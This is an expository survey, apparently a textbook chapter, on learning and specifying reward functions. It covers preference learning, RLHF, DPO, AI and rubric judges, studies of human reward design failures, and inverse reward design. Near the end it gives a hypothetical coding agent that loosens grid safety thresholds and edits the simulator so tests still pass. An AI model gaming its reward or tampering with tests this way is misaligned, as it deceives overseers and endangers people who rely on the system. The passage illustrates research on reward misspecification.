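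The last reply concerns wrong theories of the demonstrator. No theory of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake distorts the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the reward, which preserves the ranking of policies, but assuming the wrong discount factor can change the ranking. Suppose a person chooses 5 points now over 10 points in ten steps because, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth only about 3.5 now. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.99$ will conclude that the later reward is below about 5.5, when it is really 10.

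Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under additional assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

In the two-route example, suppose that one driver in ten isn't paying attention and picks a route at random, but the observer doesn't know this. If 80% of all drivers take A, then 83% of attentive drivers do, and the true reward gap is 1.61, but the observer infers 1.39. If 94% take A, then 98.9% of attentive drivers do, and the true gap is 4.49, but the observer infers 2.75. The same mistake about the drivers causes an error of 0.22 in the first case and 1.74 in the second. Reward estimates are therefore most sensitive to this kind of mistake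 for options that demonstrators almost never choose, such as driving into a barrier, and a planner may need those estimates to avoid bad options.

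## Rewards learned from human and machine judgments

Most people could tell whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a backflip, but few could demonstrate one by controlling its joints, and a formula for a good backflip is hard to write. Preference learning therefore fits a reward model to people's judgments of which of two behaviors is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can only recognize the desired behavior. It also had to work with non-experts and take little of their time.

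### From choices to rewards

A comparison doesn't come with a number, so the learner needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which assumes that odds multiply. If people choose behavior A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, they should choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each behavior can have a single score $R$, and the difference between two scores gives the log odds:

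$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = R_A - R_B.$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers A to B. Solving for the probability gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \sigma(R_A - R_B), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The maximum-entropy method gives the same formula for a choice between two routes. The score is usually the behavior's return under the reward model. If 75% of people prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the return gap is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Chess ratings use the same idea, and a player expected to score 75% against an opponent is rated about 191 points higher.

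To fit the reward model, the algorithm minimizes

$$L = -\sum \ln \sigma(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}}),$$

which is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. If the model gives A a 75% chance, the loss is 0.29 when the person chooses A and 1.39 when the person chooses B. When 75% of the answers favor A, the slope of the average loss with respect to the gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - 0.75$, so training moves the gap toward $\ln 3$. If every answer favors A, the slope never reaches zero and the gap keeps growing. Developers therefore need some way to limit the rewards, such as a penalty on large weights in the network.

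### Learning from short clips

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard model-free algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The system fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

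The reward model averaged three neural networks, and the system mostly selected pairs on which the networks disagreed for people to compare. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this allowance, a careless answer could badly distort the fit. If the predicted rewards for a pair differ by 10 points, a wrong answer adds about 10 to the loss. With the allowance, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so a single answer adds at most about 3.

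On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behavior that usually comes before success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

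Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In Qbert, the agent failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score with a similar learning algorithm, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car.

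The backflip is better evidence for the position because no reward function was available for it. The simulated robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. However, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the system collected them all at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies could go on indefinitely. The reward model had not learned enough from the early clips about the situations the agent reached later.

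These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. PEBBLE (2021) needed less feedback because it reused the agent's past experience each time the reward model changed. More recent robot reward models start from large pretrained networks and can often judge a new task without new comparisons. Preference learning has had its greatest influence on language models.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models

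Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them. Developers then train a reward model $r(x,y)$, typically another language model that outputs a single number, to score an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize

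$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term penalizes the policy for making answers much more likely than they were at the start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers that people compared, where the reward model is more reliable.

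The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a starting model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and people prefer B with odds of 3 to 1, so its reward is higher by $\ln 3$. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives B 43% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives B 69% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always.

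OpenAI used this recipe in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

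The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Everything in it is a probability that one of the two language models can calculate, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reinforcement learning loop. In the example with $\beta = 1$, B's probability rises from 20% to 43% and A's falls from 80% to 57%. The ratio of B's probability to A's triples, matching the 3 to 1 odds.

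DPO is simpler but less flexible, because basic DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, while a separate reward model can score new answers that the policy writes during training. Most datasets contain just one judgment per pair. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model restrains the policy less than the formula implies.

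### Judgments by AI models

A language model can also make the comparisons. Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, then trained a reward model on its choices. Google researchers later compared AI and human labels on a summarization task. Human raters preferred the summaries of a model trained with AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human labels. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for ordinary summaries, but weaker evidence that they can do so for answers that human raters find hard to check. Yu and colleagues describe similar systems in which vision-language models generate comparisons from images.

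Other systems use a rubric, which divides the judgment into separate items. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for mentioning an emergency warning sign, 3 for the correct dose and 1 for plain language. If a judge model finds that an answer meets only the first and last items, the reward is 6/9, or about 0.67. Rubrics share one advantage of verifiable rewards, which is that a designer can read and correct each item. They can also be used for questions that no program can check, although a model still decides whether an answer meets each item.

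Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method from Scale AI, trained language models this way. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, it improved scores by up to roughly 30% relative to training with a judge that gave a single overall rating. In the best version, the judge received the rubric and combined the items itself, which makes the reward harder to inspect than a fixed sum.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) applies AI judgments to control problems. In its method, EARS, two language models discuss a task and write a few features as code, with a plausible range for each feature's total over an episode. For a pandemic policy, the features might be days that patients spend in critical condition and days of lockdown. EARS then draws hypothetical totals from these ranges, and a judge compares them.

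Suppose the judge prefers 10 critical days and 60 lockdown days to 30 critical days and 20 lockdown days. The judge has accepted 40 more lockdown days to avoid 20 critical days, so a critical day must be worse than two lockdown days. If the judge also prefers 30 and 20 to 20 and 80, a critical day must be less bad than six lockdown days. EARS chooses its next question from the pairs whose ranking still depends on which of the remaining weights are used. Its pairs differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to judge.

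The researchers tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. When a language model judged the pairs from a written description of the objectives, the resulting rewards agreed better with the true reward than rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same description. Even an extremely detailed description often didn't help the direct approach. The researchers measured agreement by how similarly each reward and the true reward ranked 500 episodes from agents training on the true reward. That measure may miss strange behavior that an agent would find only by optimizing the learned reward. The study used simulated and AI judges, not people.

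### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

All these methods depend on an assumption about how the judge compares clips. The usual assumption is that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people care more about how good the decisions in each clip were.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the common theory predicts that people are indifferent. Knox and colleagues instead use regret, the return that an agent loses by not acting optimally. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

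$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr],$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible return from a state. The clip toward the goal has a regret of 0. The clip away from it has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with its negative regret.

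To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars, and asked them to compare clips. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model, 0.57 for the regret model and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for the choices people actually made. The regret model therefore fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices very well. The game may also have been unfavorable to the regret model, because the researchers designed it to make the best action hard for people to work out.

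With enough human data, both models led to nearly optimal policies. With less data, the regret model did so more often.

The theories also differ in identifiability. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the optimal policies, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. A judge who always prefers the higher reward will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then be worse on average than the safe option. A judge who evaluates the decision itself would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9.

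Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward, because the constant cancels. Rewards of −1 per step and +1 per step therefore fit the data equally well, but the agent should hurry to the goal under the first and avoid it forever under the second.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns each action's optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for worse ones. Using the exact advantage as a reward does little harm, because the best policies stay the same and the agent gets immediate feedback on every decision. This may explain why assuming summed reward works well in practice even though it describes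 people poorly.

Errors in the learned advantage can do more damage. If the agent can leave a state and return to it with a positive total, it can collect reward forever by repeating the loop. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has a reason to end the episode even when it should continue. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 small experiments, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those 75. The researchers reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the end of an episode, where the reward is zero.

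Mistaking an advantage for a reward could matter more for an agent that plans. At the junction with the café, the learned function would reward turning left rather than reaching the café, so it would mislead such an agent after the roadworks.

Knox and colleagues think the regret theory makes better sense of how developers already train chatbots. RLHF usually treats each reply as a separate task, as if it had no effect on the rest of the conversation. This is correct for an advantage, which already includes later consequences, but would be a strange way to use a reward.

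Another option is to change how people judge, so that they answer in the way the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes doing this by training people and by designing the interface that asks them questions.

### Choosing what to ask

Because people's time is limited, it matters which questions they are asked. One measure of a question's value is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from hearing the answer. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. If one predicts a 90% chance that a person will prefer clip A and the other predicts 10%, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both predict 50%, the answer is just as hard to predict but provides no information about which model is right.

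Learning about the reward is not always useful for choosing a policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes are plausible in the time it has. Both include a cherry and neither includes a pear, but one includes an apple and the other corn. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

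Their method, IDRL, turns this into a general rule:

1. Sample several reward functions that fit the answers so far, and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should provide the most information about that difference.
4. Update the reward model and repeat.

Suppose the rewards for the foods are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference in reward between the two routes then has a variance of 2. An exact answer about the apple reduces this variance to 1, and an exact answer about the corn then reduces it to 0. An answer about the cherry alone leaves it at 2.

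The table shows how far each policy's return fell short of the best policy's after 20 questions on two simulated tasks, in which a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Lower numbers are better.

| Rule for choosing questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward in general | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
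| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

On these tasks, asking about the reward in general was no better than asking random questions. But IDRL needed far more computation, taking about 40 hours on each task compared with 2 or 3 for the simpler rules. On a set of standard robot tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few of them. All the answers came from programs, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer the questions that IDRL selects. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained this way for one environment may not generalize well to others. In the food example, if a new route made the pear reachable, the robot would have no information about it.

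### Asking about imagined behavior

Most preference methods show people clips of what the agent has actually done. Recording these clips on a physical robot can be slow, and some of the most informative mistakes are dangerous. A dynamics model can generate the clips instead, which connects preference learning to model-based policy search.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) asked users to give a numerical reward to every step of such imagined behavior. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, reduce this burden by asking for comparisons of whole paths. Their method, MoP-RL, works as follows:

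1. The robot explores, and the algorithm fits a dynamics model to the data.
2. A planner imagines many action sequences, scores them with the current reward model, and draws new sequences close to the best ones. It repeats this several times.
3. The algorithm saves imagined paths from every round of planning, including poor ones from the early rounds.
4. A person compares the pairs of saved paths that should provide the most information about the reward.
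5. The algorithm updates the reward model, and the planner uses it to choose the robot's next actions.

The planner generates the paths anyway, so the questions need no extra simulation. Pairs from only the final round would look almost the same to people. The later rounds are still useful because they show what the robot currently believes the person wants, so the person can correct a mistake before the robot acts on it.

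MoP-RL can also start from a few imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, runs the policy inside the dynamics model with different amounts of random noise, and assumes that paths with less noise are better. This produces initial comparisons without human judgments. Liu and colleagues report that MoP-RL needed significantly fewer interactions with the environment than model-free preference learning. The same dynamics model can also serve several users with different preferences.

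The approach depends on an accurate dynamics model. *RENEW* (2026) considers a maze in which a faulty model lets the agent pass through walls. A person who judges only progress toward the exit may prefer the impossible shortcut, and a reward model trained on that preference will then lead the planner to exploit the error. *RENEW* instead asks people which path is more physically plausible and uses the answers to correct the dynamics model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each path's return with its log-probability under the dynamics model. People therefore need to answer separate questions about what they want and what is physically possible.

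### Robometer, a general reward model for robots

Asking new questions for every task still takes a lot of work. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents Robometer, a single reward model intended to work across many robots and tasks. It takes a written instruction and a video and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed.

Earlier models of this kind learned mostly from successful demonstrations, which are easy to label because progress can rise evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A failed attempt has no such obvious labels, since a robot may carry a marker most of the way to a cup, drop it, and start again. Judging a successful attempt to be better than a failed one is much easier, so Liang and colleagues added such comparisons to the training.

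Their dataset contains about 1.06 million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with some videos of people. It includes real and simulated attempts, many of them failures. The researchers construct the comparisons automatically, without asking people to judge pairs:

- A successful attempt is better than a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video that matches the instruction is better than a video of a different task.
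- A normal video is better than one that includes a section played backward, which looks as if the robot is undoing its work.

Robometer builds on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. During training, it receives two videos of eight frames each, and the equal length prevents it from using duration as a sign of quality. It predicts progress and the chance of success at every frame of the first video, and which of the two videos is better. The training loss adds the errors on all three predictions. When a robot uses the model, it needs only one video, and the progress estimate serves as the reward.

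The researchers tested how well the model ranked attempts that failed, partly succeeded or succeeded, in scenes it had not seen in training. They measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the correct order. The gap is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

| Training | Ranking correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
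| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons improved the ranking considerably even when the data contained no real failures. RoboReward, the strongest earlier model in this test, reached 0.50.

Better rankings also led to better policies. On a real robot arm, Liang and colleagues used Robometer's rewards to improve a policy that succeeded on 20% of attempts. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded on 85%, compared with 55% when it trained on RoboReward's rewards. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward produced no improvement. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object. In one analysis, RoboReward produced 45 false reports of success and Robometer produced none.

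In a separate test of failure detection, Robometer detected 77% of failures on average but also flagged 30% of successful attempts as failures. It judges attempts from video alone, so it can miss a weak grip until the object falls. Its training data also can't cover every rare way a task can fail.

In another experiment, the researchers combined Robometer with DreamZero, a model that generates short videos of possible futures along with the actions that would lead to them. At each decision, DreamZero generated six futures, Robometer scored them, and the robot carried out the actions from the highest-scoring one. Success at putting an ice cream on the correct plate in a cluttered scene rose from 20% to 70%. The robot planned without a reward formula, but each decision took about 28 seconds of computation for 1.6 seconds of movement. Nearly all of that time went into generating the videos,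 while scoring them took a second or less.

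## Can designers write the reward they mean?

A written formula saves the effort of collecting sampled rewards, demonstrations or judgments. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how often designers write the reward they mean. The known-reward assumption is mild if they usually succeed, but if they often fail, an algorithm given the exact formula will often optimize the wrong objective.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

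*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means training an agent on a draft reward, watching what it does and adjusting the reward.

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people doing this for an hour each. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. The task, Hungry–Thirsty, is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and must then go back to the water.

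Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. A reward failed if even the best policy for it fell short at the task. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 5 of the 30 rewards failed. With them in opposite corners, 16 failed (53%).

### Judging steps instead of sums

The table shows two of the failed rewards beside the task's own measure.

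| State | Task's measure | Designer A | Designer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Designer A reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to avoid thirst than hunger. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible for a single step.

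A simplified trip shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. If it walks to the food without getting thirsty, it earns the same on the way. It can then eat for about 10 steps before it gets thirsty, earning 1 per step, which is $10 \times (1 - 0.3) = 7$ points more than staying. On the walk back it is thirsty and earns −1 per step, which is $9 \times (0.3 + 1) = 11.7$ points less than staying. Even a lucky trip therefore earns 4.7 points less than staying at the water.

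Under designer B's reward, the same trip gains 5 points and loses 4.95, but thirst interrupts about 61% of nine-step walks, so staying at the water is better on average. When the food is three steps away, the walk back loses 1.65 points, so the agent should go and eat. A designer who tested this reward only with the food nearby would miss this problem.

Most participants (83%) ranked the states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the failed rewards. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simpler example of the same mistake. If an agent earns 1 point for each step toward a goal and 0 for other steps, it can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving. A reward of −1 per step until the goal avoids this, because the return is then the negative of the time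 taken. Knox recommends choosing rewards whose total has a plain meaning.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also overfit a reward to the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues checked this for the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfit, because a reward they discarded clearly outperformed their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that gave an agent about 28 steps without hunger per training episode and submitted one that gave about 0.2 with the same algorithm.

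The researchers also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one, with a Kendall correlation of 0.07.

The 68% is weaker evidence of bad design than the 53%. Participants could win a bonus for how well their own reward and algorithm performed together, so they had no incentive to write a reward that worked with other algorithms. The 68% does suggest that a formula may need to change when the algorithm does. Similarly, MC-PILCO and PILCO learned best from cost functions of different widths. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable aid to learning. The SafePILCO researchers similarly trained on their own formulas and measured success with the original rewards.

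### Published rewards for driving

Driving, unlike Hungry–Thirsty, has no simple measure of success. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, studies 10 of them closely, and develops eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function.

| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring results? | 13 of 19 publications did this |
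| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Can an agent exploit a loophole? | A racing car kept to the middle of the track because the reward favored it |
| Does it leave out something important? | Without passenger comfort, harsh braking costs nothing |
| Does it count something twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs overlap |
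| Did the designers use trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the published description complete? | Only 1 of 10 was |

The researchers treat failure on any of the first four as a fault and failure on the others as a warning.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road it drives and loses 1 for a crash. Crashing after four stretches then gives a return of 3, which is higher than the return of 0 for staying parked.

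The check for risk asks how often a car could crash before the reward favored leaving it parked. One of the two rewards that passed the parked-car test gave 1 point for crossing an intersection and took away 10 for a collision, along with a small penalty per step. Ignoring the small penalty, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$1 \cdot p - 10\,(1 - p) = 0,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a safe crossing. The solution is $p = 10/11$, so the reward favors driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in eleven. Knox and colleagues converted these thresholds into kilometers per collision. The strictest of the nine rewards would still approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

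A designer might set a low collision penalty on purpose, because with a high one, an agent that drives badly at first could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also recommend guiding the agent with methods such as potential-based shaping. Eight of the closely studied papers rewarded particular ways of driving, and none of them separated this guidance from the true objective.

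Some difficulties would remain even with better habits. A natural measure of progress is the share of the route completed. By this measure, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would much prefer the second taxi. Passenger comfort and obedience to the law are even harder to measure and to weigh against progress. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that driving research still paid too little attention to reward design.

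### Whether the failures generalize

One objection is that Hungry–Thirsty is artificial. It was also the only task Booth and colleagues tested, and some participants were advanced undergraduates. More importantly, the task's own measure was a correct reward. Any participant could have entered it, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added guidance. This suggests that training designers could prevent many of the mistakes.

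The reply is less persuasive for harder tasks. In the experiments with the Reward Design Agent, agents trained on the success check alone mostly failed, so designers need to add guidance. The driving rewards also came from published research by teams who had far more than an hour to write them. The foam-block experiment with PILCO is a fair counterexample, since its cost function needed only the distance from a target. Designers probably do well when one measurable quantity captures success, but much worse when they have to balance several.

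Another reply is that the first draft of a reward doesn't have to be right, because designers can watch the agent and revise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested automated versions of this process, in which language models write and revise the reward code. On 21 simulated tasks, combining a few simple improvements produced higher scores than earlier methods.

However, higher scores didn't always mean better behavior. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On tasks that required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. Policies that the researchers scripted to hop backward or rock in place earned comparable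 rewards.

The raters' judgments of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on simple tabletop tasks, but only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. Only two raters took part, both authors, but the force on the arm and the rewards of the scripted policies don't depend on their opinions. Revision can fix the faults a designer notices, but contact force, for example, is hard to see in a video.

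### Checking a reward against preferences

Designers can also test a reward before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how often a reward ranks behaviors as a person does. Without ties, it is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree.

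Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time then has an expected return of 4, higher than the parked car's, though most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks five correctly, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Potential-based shaping, a harmless learning aid, doesn't change the coefficient when all the behaviors share the same distribution of starting states.

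Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry–Thirsty, with and without the coefficient. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without it and 93% of the time with it. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96. The coefficient clearly helped, but the study supplied a ranking of 12 behaviors, which a program had produced from the task's own measure. In practice an expert would have to rank the behaviors, and the study did not count the time this would take.

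Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of test runs when the designers could see the coefficient, and in 20% when they couldn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even with the coefficient, designers adjusted the weights about 44 times on average. The researchers therefore replaced the handwritten weights with a reward model trained directly on the preferences.

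*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps a written formula but helps the designer identify the outcomes that matter, then uses preference questions to narrow down their weights. Both approaches still depend on which behaviors people compare, so a reward can match every judgment and still be wrong about something nobody thought to include.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses situations that the designer did not foresee. It treats the written reward as evidence about the intended objective, not as its definition. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and so forgets to penalize lava.

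The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environment they have in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the written reward, $w^*$ the intended one and $\tilde M$ that environment, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{return under } w^* \text{ of the behavior that } \tilde w \text{ produces in } \tilde M]\bigr).$$

A larger $\beta$ represents a more skillful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward, given the written one. If $\tilde M$ contains no lava, every reward value for lava leads to the same behavior there, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava.

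The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose lava could be worth −20, 0 or 20 with equal probability. A short route through lava has a return of 8 plus the value of the lava, and a detour has a return of 6. The short route returns 8 on average, so a robot that maximizes average return drives into the lava. A robot that maximizes its worst-case return takes the detour, because the short route could return −12.

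In simulations, robots that combined this inference with worst-case planning entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the only inputs were 50 raw measurements per square, none of which directly identified lava. The method worked less well when a classifier had already labeled each square as a familiar terrain.

Booth and colleagues say their study supports this approach because rewards like designer B's work in one layout and fail in another. But inverse reward design assumes that designers write rewards that are roughly right for the environment they expect, apart from random errors, and many of the study's participants made the systematic error of judging single steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested no human designers and acknowledge that biased errors need a better model. Their robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are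 valuable, such as a pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer about such cases.

### Capable optimizers and imperfect rewards

The failures described so far involve particular rewards that someone could repair. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for a sufficiently capable agent, almost any fixed reward based on outcomes leads to disaster. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out this strategy, but there are too many possible strategies to rule out one by one.

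They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the value of acting with no information, as an untrained robot does when it falls over and lies there. The other is the value of skillfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be much lower because the agent may rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call performance catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

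Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward, in bits, that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right].$$

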